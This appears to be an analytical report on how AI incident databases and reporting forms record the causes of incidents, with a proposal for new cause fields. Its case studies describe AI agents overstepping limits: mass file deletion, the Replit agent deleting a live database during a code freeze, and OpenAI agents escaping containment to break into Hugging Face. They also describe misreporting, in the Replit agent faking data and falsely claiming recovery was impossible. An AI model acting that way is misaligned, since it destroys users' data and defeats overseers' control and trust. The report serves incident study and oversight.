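|---|---|---|
| Facts | An agent permanently deleted 9,000 files in four minutes. | Corrected timeline, with the number of files recovered |
| Model-level cause | Provisional: the agent treated files with the same name as copies. The source is its own message. | Confirmed in reruns. Two other models made the same mistake about as often, so replacing the model would not be enough. |
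| Other causes | The key allowed permanent deletion (confirmed from its settings). No confirmation step (date of removal unknown). | The company removed the step in the spring without checking how often customers had used it to cancel a deletion. |
| Missing evidence | The developer's training records, requested on day 3 | The developer declined to provide them. |
| Immediate action | Replaced the key | Restored the confirmation step and gave the agent a tool to compare files' contents |
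| Where the tracing stopped | Not yet decided | Training: the evidence ran out. Confirmation step: a further answer would not have changed a recommendation. |

The first report should give the source of each provisional cause, so that readers can distinguish a setting someone has checked from an explanation the agent gave. Forms must accept "not yet known" as an answer, because a company with five days to fill in a compulsory root-cause box will probably enter whichever cause is closest to the harm.

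The final report should state the stop rule and, for each line of causes, which part of the rule ended the search. It should also name the provisional causes that the investigators have dropped, because other people may have acted on them. For example, a company that switched models after reading the first report would need to know that the new model is about as likely to delete its files as the old one.

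Some companies will send the first report and never finish the final one. A regulator can set a deadline for the final report, require a short update every four weeks until then, as the EU code does, and publish the names of companies that miss the deadline. Until the final report arrives, anyone who repeats the causes given in the first report should label them provisional.

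## What AI incident databases record about causes

Most people who study AI incidents will search a public database, where an editor or a program has summarized each incident in a short entry, and will never read a final report. If the entries record causes well, researchers can find out whether the same cause recurs at different companies. Otherwise, people may keep repeating an explanation for years after investigators have withdrawn it.

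The AI Incident Database, one of the largest of these collections, held 962 incidents in March 2025. By November 2026, MIT's separate AI Incident Tracker had classified 1,600 of the database's incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The OECD runs its own monitor, and the AIAAIC repository collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation.

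### How an entry is made

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how incidents are added to the database. Someone submits a source, such as a news article or a court filing, and an editor checks whether it describes an event the database already covers. If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also records the alleged developer and deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the AI systems involved.

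The editors use the word "alleged" because they do not judge every claim in their sources. The guide tells them not to guess a developer from a product's style or popularity, and to leave out a name if no source establishes it. It also warns that a system can play an important part in an incident without being faulty or the only cause.

Editors apply the but-for test to the AI system to decide whether an event belongs in the database. The test covers only the link between the system and the harm, so nobody has to ask why the system behaved as it did. An entry on the deleted archive could pass with only the statement "an AI agent deleted 9,000 files."

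The role fields are broad. A developer can be a company that built an agent on someone else's model, and a deployer can be an attacker or an ordinary user. Users have no separate field, so an editor who lists a user as a harmed party has no obvious place to record anything the user did that contributed to the incident.

Near misses count only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If the filing company's confirmation step had stopped the agent from deleting the archive, the event usually would not qualify, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. This rule keeps the database manageable but leaves out many events that would help researchers learn which safeguards work.

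The OECD's monitor has no comparable editing stage. It finds incidents in news coverage and publishes AI-generated text that summarizes each event and explains why it counts as an incident or a hazard. Its other fields cover details such as the type of harm, the industry and the people affected. None of them is for causes, so any causal claim appears in the AI-generated text.

The AIAAIC repository accepts submissions from the public and, like the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on the news and trade press. Its definition of an incident, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, covers sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm.

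### Codes for causes

Some entries in the AI Incident Database also carry codes from taxonomies that outside contributors maintain. The database's *List of taxonomies* contains three, one that classifies harms and two that deal with causes.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy records what a system was for, how it worked and which technical failure led to the harm. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed and "potential" if it probably did. Annotators support each label with a passage from a report and can add an explanation. The most common known failure, in 68 incidents, is poor generalisation, which roughly means that a model performed badly in conditions unlike those in its training. The most common potential failure, in 26 incidents, is a limited dataset.

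Annotators label a cause "potential" when it probably contributed to the incident, which is also the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's standard for a contributing factor. However, the annotators usually have only press reports as evidence, whereas the Bureau's investigators can examine the wreckage.

Few entries have GMF codes. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted 188 coded incidents out of more than 750. If nobody has coded any since, about 12% of the database now has them. The most common labels also suggest an older generation of AI, with 74 incidents labeled as visual object detection and 37 as autonomous driving, compared with 18 as chatbots. The GMF taxonomy covers only technical failures, so annotators can't use it to record a manager's decision to drop a safeguard.

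The second set of causal codes comes from MIT's AI Risk Repository. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed these totals in July 2026.

| Code | What it records | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The main cause of the risk | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | When the risk occurred | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

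Each row adds up to 988, about 62% of the 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker. A language model assigned the codes. According to the tracker's introductory page, nobody has yet completed a systematic validation study. But another page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the model's codes match expert consensus about as well as two experts' codes match each other. That result is due to appear in an article.

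The codes would be easy to misread even if they were all accurate. Under the entity code, AI is the main cause of 71% of incidents, but the code allows only one main cause per incident. It also groups a developer's engineers, a deployer's managers and a careless user under "human". The code is defined as the entity "presented as the main cause", so it partly measures how journalists wrote about the incident.

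The totals also reveal an oddity. Even if every incident with a human or "other" main cause was intentional, that would account for only 289 of the 416 intentional incidents:

416 − (281 + 8) = 127

At least 127 incidents must therefore have both the "AI" and "intentional" codes. The taxonomy's example of an intentional risk is an AI that somebody has programmed to deceive, and there is a strong case that the programmer is the main cause there. Some of the 127 codings may be defensible, but a researcher should read a sample before using the entity code to decide who needs to change their behaviour.

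The timing code is the most likely to mislead, because it records when the risk occurred, not when its causes arose. Only 2% of incidents are coded "before deployment", but it would be a serious mistake to read that as the share with causes in training or testing. The deleted archive, for example, would be coded "after deployment", although the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks long before any customer used it.

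### The OECD's 29 questions

The OECD has also designed a form with direct questions about causes. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory. They hope governments will adopt the form so that reports from different countries are comparable.

One mandatory question asks how the AI system relates to the incident. The person reporting can choose more than one answer.

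| Answer | Does it fit the deleted archive? |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | Yes, since the agent made the mistake and deleted the files |
| Contributing factor | Yes, if the reporter thinks the access key mattered more |
| Failure to act | Possibly, since the agent did not stop to ask |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | Possibly, if the office manager should have supervised the agent |
| Human error | Yes, by the filing company |
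| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | Nothing suggests it |

The first two answers depend on who fills in the form. An engineer at the filing company would be tempted to call the agent the direct cause, and one at the model's developer to call it a contributing factor. Both could defend their choice, because the loss would not have happened without both the agent's mistake and the key.

"Human error" covers errors by developers, operators and users, including poor configuration and inadequate monitoring. The filing company's removal of its confirmation step would probably go here, although it was a deliberate choice and the form has no heading for management decisions.

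There is also no option for "not yet known", so a reporter would have to choose "other" and explain. Sidhu and colleagues contrast this with the European Commission's template, where reporters at first describe only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definite root causes for the final report.

Reporters can also answer four optional questions about whether the incident involved unintended use, the training data, the model itself or several AI systems interacting, with room for a short explanation of each. They can also give steps to reproduce the incident, which could be the most useful answer on the form for an investigator who wants to rerun the job. A single optional field covers the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, so a reporter can name a company without stating its role.

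Perset and colleagues intended the form for anyone who knows about an incident. They accept that policymakers may need further guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access. This division of work is reasonable as long as users of the data remember that the person who ticked a box may have only read about the incident in the news.

### What studies of the records have found

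Researchers have complained for years that database entries contain too little about how the AI systems worked. Turri and Dzombak made this complaint in 2023 in *Why We Need to Know More*, a study of how people document AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite the study for a broader warning that collecting information about incidents does not by itself reduce risk.

The Tempe crash is an exception. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Carl Macrae used public reports about the crash to identify 24 sources of risk, some technological and others organisational or cultural. Macrae could do this because official investigators had published their findings, whereas most incidents in the database have no such report.

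The editors tried to fill the gap by asking developers and deployers for their accounts, and in 2023 they began to tag such accounts as "responses". Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents then in the database, with 4,743 attached reports, and found 163 tagged responses to 48 incidents. About 97% of these did not meet the database's definition of a response. Many recorded what victims or legislators had done, and in others a spokesperson answered a journalist's question. For example, when a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said customers could tailor it.

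Only five responses were official statements that companies had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, which had posted racist messages, and an incident report on a security robot that had hit a toddler. In these statements, the companies promised to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned or would change. The editors' request has therefore produced almost no information about causes.

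Companies that were easy to identify were not more likely to respond. A single organisation was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a response. This evidence is weak, because only 48 incidents had a response and many tags were on the wrong kind of document. Still, it is some evidence that naming a company in an entry is not enough to get an explanation from it.

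Richards and colleagues also talked to someone who had submitted many reports and who stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out. This is a sensible stopping rule for a busy contributor, but the entry doesn't record which reason applied, so readers can't tell whether a missing cause is unknown or whether nobody had time to look for it.

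Their paper incorrectly states that no incident had speculative labels from experts, although Paeth and colleagues had already counted 188 entries with GMF codes.

Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, explain why better reporting would not settle every question about causes. It may be impossible to establish whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Even mandatory reporting could not recover logs that companies never kept or that were destroyed. In other cases, nobody can date the first cause. For example, the Dutch government wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and it is unclear when the algorithm first influenced decisions.

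The editors may group similar events as "variants" if they involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. An editor therefore has to judge what caused two events to decide whether they belong together, even though an ordinary entry has no field for causes. This can be difficult with car crashes, because investigators' reports sometimes lack the technical details needed to distinguish one crash from another.

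Language models might supply some of the missing causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who also produced the automated MIT codes for the database. Mylius used language models to read incident reports, suggest possible causes and arrange them in fault trees. Given a news story about the deleted archive, a model could easily suggest that the key had too many permissions, which an investigator could check in minutes. It could not determine from the story that the developer's test team was waiting for money. It might still suggest inadequate testing, because that is true of many incidents. Editors should therefore check any cause that comes from such a tree.

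### Comparing entries with fuller inquiries

The Hugging Face incident is a good test of how many of an incident's reported causes a database records, because OpenAI and others published so much about it. The table compares the causes they reported with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, as it stood in late November 2026, and with the OECD's summaries in its two entries, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026).

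| Cause in the fuller accounts | AI Incident Database | OECD summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory | Yes, as a flaw in a "package-registry proxy" | Unspecified "vulnerabilities" |
| Messages between agents | Yes, in the editor's notes | No |
| Impossible tasks | Names the test but not the problem | No |
| Model persistence | No | No |
| Exposed credentials | No | No |
| Flaws at Hugging Face | Names the infrastructure but not the flaws | Unspecified "vulnerabilities" |
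| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Only in attached news articles, and indirectly | Says that OpenAI did not notice for days |
| The alert of 27 June | No | No |
| Tests resumed on 7 July | No | No |

The AI Incident Database clearly records two of the nine causes. Its entry traces the attack back only as far as the flaw that let the agents out, and does not mention that OpenAI's staff had let an earlier run continue after an alert. The entry names OpenAI as developer, deployer and one of the harmed parties, but leaves out JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

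The editors kept the entry up to date in other ways. Their notes include an outside reconstruction from 25 September, which found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened links during the attack. They also attached 12 reports, including an article about the employees who had warned OpenAI's executives. But the 12 don't include OpenAI's technical report or the outside review, the two documents that contain most of what anyone has established about causes.

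The OECD's second entry covers the agents' attack on a customer of another company, Modal Labs. The AI Incident Database treats this attack as part of the same incident. Someone using the OECD's monitor to count break-ins by AI agents could easily count this incident twice.

The entries on the Replit deletion concentrate on the agent. The title of the AI Incident Database entry attributes the loss to unauthorised commands that the agent ran during a code freeze. The entry lists Replit as both developer and deployer but does not list Anthropic, whose models the agent largely relied on. It also lists the "Replit AI agent" among the developers and deployers, although under the 2026 editorial guide it would belong in the field for systems.

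The summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also describes the agent as ignoring its instructions. It mentions general concerns about safeguards but omits the lack of separation between development and live databases, the cause that mattered most for prevention. The accompanying explanation still refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The description in the AI Incident Database, by contrast, records that the agent wrongly claimed recovery was impossible.

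Part of the problem is the news articles that databases start from. The Register's headline, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), attributes the deletion to Replit, while Fortune (2025) attributed it to an AI agent. An editor or a program that has to summarise such articles in 80 words will usually trace the causes no further than the journalists did.

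The OECD's monitor attributed the PocketOS deletion to the agent and Anthropic's break-ins to misconfigured tests. In each case, it repeated the most prominent explanation at the time, so the cause it records is not always the AI.

These few incidents are only an illustration, because they all involve AI agents and are much better documented than most. Other entries could keep more of the causes or fewer. To measure how many causes the entries leave out, a researcher would need a random sample of thoroughly investigated incidents and two people to independently compare each entry with its investigation.

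### In defence of the databases

Judging an 80-word entry as if it were an investigation would be unfair, because the editors cannot demand logs or interview staff. When an incident is new, they may have only a company's statement and a few articles based on it. Aviation databases contain better information about causes because governments pay investigators to collect it.

The editors also have good reason to be cautious. The Replit entry may leave out Anthropic because the attached reports didn't establish which model deleted the data. An editor who assumed that an agent used the most popular model would sometimes accuse the wrong company. Under the guide, editors leave gaps rather than risk such mistakes, which is the right choice for a public record about named organisations.

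Short, uniform entries also help researchers find patterns that no single investigation would show. Richards and colleagues found 41 Tesla crashes among incidents involving large technology companies, and 44 cases of fraud or attempted fraud, nearly all with deepfakes. In MIT's tracker, the share of incidents attributed mainly to humans rather than AI rose every year from 2021 to 2025. This trend is plausible even if many individual incidents are coded wrongly, because systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

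Researchers can find patterns in who was harmed or what kind of system was involved without knowing much about causes. But the entries lack the information needed to work out how often companies drop a safeguard after customers complain. The frequencies of incidents in the database are also unreliable, because a few people submit a large share of the reports. For example, seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire, and a small team of the database's editors submitted many of the reports on them.

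### Six fields for causes

Database editors could record causes without turning every entry into an investigation. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes new fields for causes, severity and harms. A smaller addition would probably be enough. Each cause would have its own row, with fields for the cause, the party in control, the evidence, the confidence, the stop rule and the date of the last revision.

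The party in control may be a supplier or a user who fits neither of the current roles. To record confidence, editors could keep the GMF labels "known" and "potential" and add "disputed". The stop rule field would record why the tracing ended, so readers could tell a cause that investigators ruled out from one that nobody examined.

The Hugging Face entry might contain these rows, dated by the latest evidence.

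| Cause | Party in control | Evidence | Confidence | Why the tracing stopped | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory | JFrog, and OpenAI as its customer | OpenAI's technical report, JFrog's release notes | Known | JFrog had fixed them | 26 August 2026 |
| Tests resumed on 7 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's technical report | Known | OpenAI left the reasons to a separate review | 26 August 2026 |
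| Impossible tasks | OpenAI and the makers of ExploitGym | Technical report, outside review | Potential | Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model | 26 August 2026 |
| Agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked | OpenAI | Outside review, which OpenAI accepts only in part | Disputed | Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the main model | 26 August 2026 |
| Weak monitoring after employees' warnings | OpenAI | New York Times article | Potential | Unclear which tests the warnings concerned | 29 September 2026 |

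The second row would help future readers most because it records that the restart mattered, that its reasons are unknown, and which document might explain it. When OpenAI's review becomes available, an editor can update that row without rewriting the whole entry. Readers can also use the dates to see how old an explanation is, which would have helped them judge the Replit entry's "permanent data loss".

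The fields would take time to fill in. At 45 minutes an incident, the whole database would need 1,200 hours:

1,600 × 0.75 = 1,200

The editors could start with incidents that have a published inquiry and mark the rest "not investigated". A language model could draft the rows, as long as an editor checked each one against a passage in the source.

Editors should name a "party in control" only when a source establishes that the party had control, and otherwise write "not established". Companies may object that the label is an accusation. It is narrower than blame, but headline writers may treat the two as the same. A company that disagreed with an entry could send evidence and ask for a correction, which would give it more reason to explain its incidents than it has had so far.

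A more serious risk is that the fields would make candid companies look worse than secretive ones. OpenAI would have many rows because it published a long report, while a company that published nothing might have none. Ranking developers by their number of known causes would penalise the ones that investigate. Researchers comparing companies should therefore also count how many of each company's incidents are labelled "not investigated".
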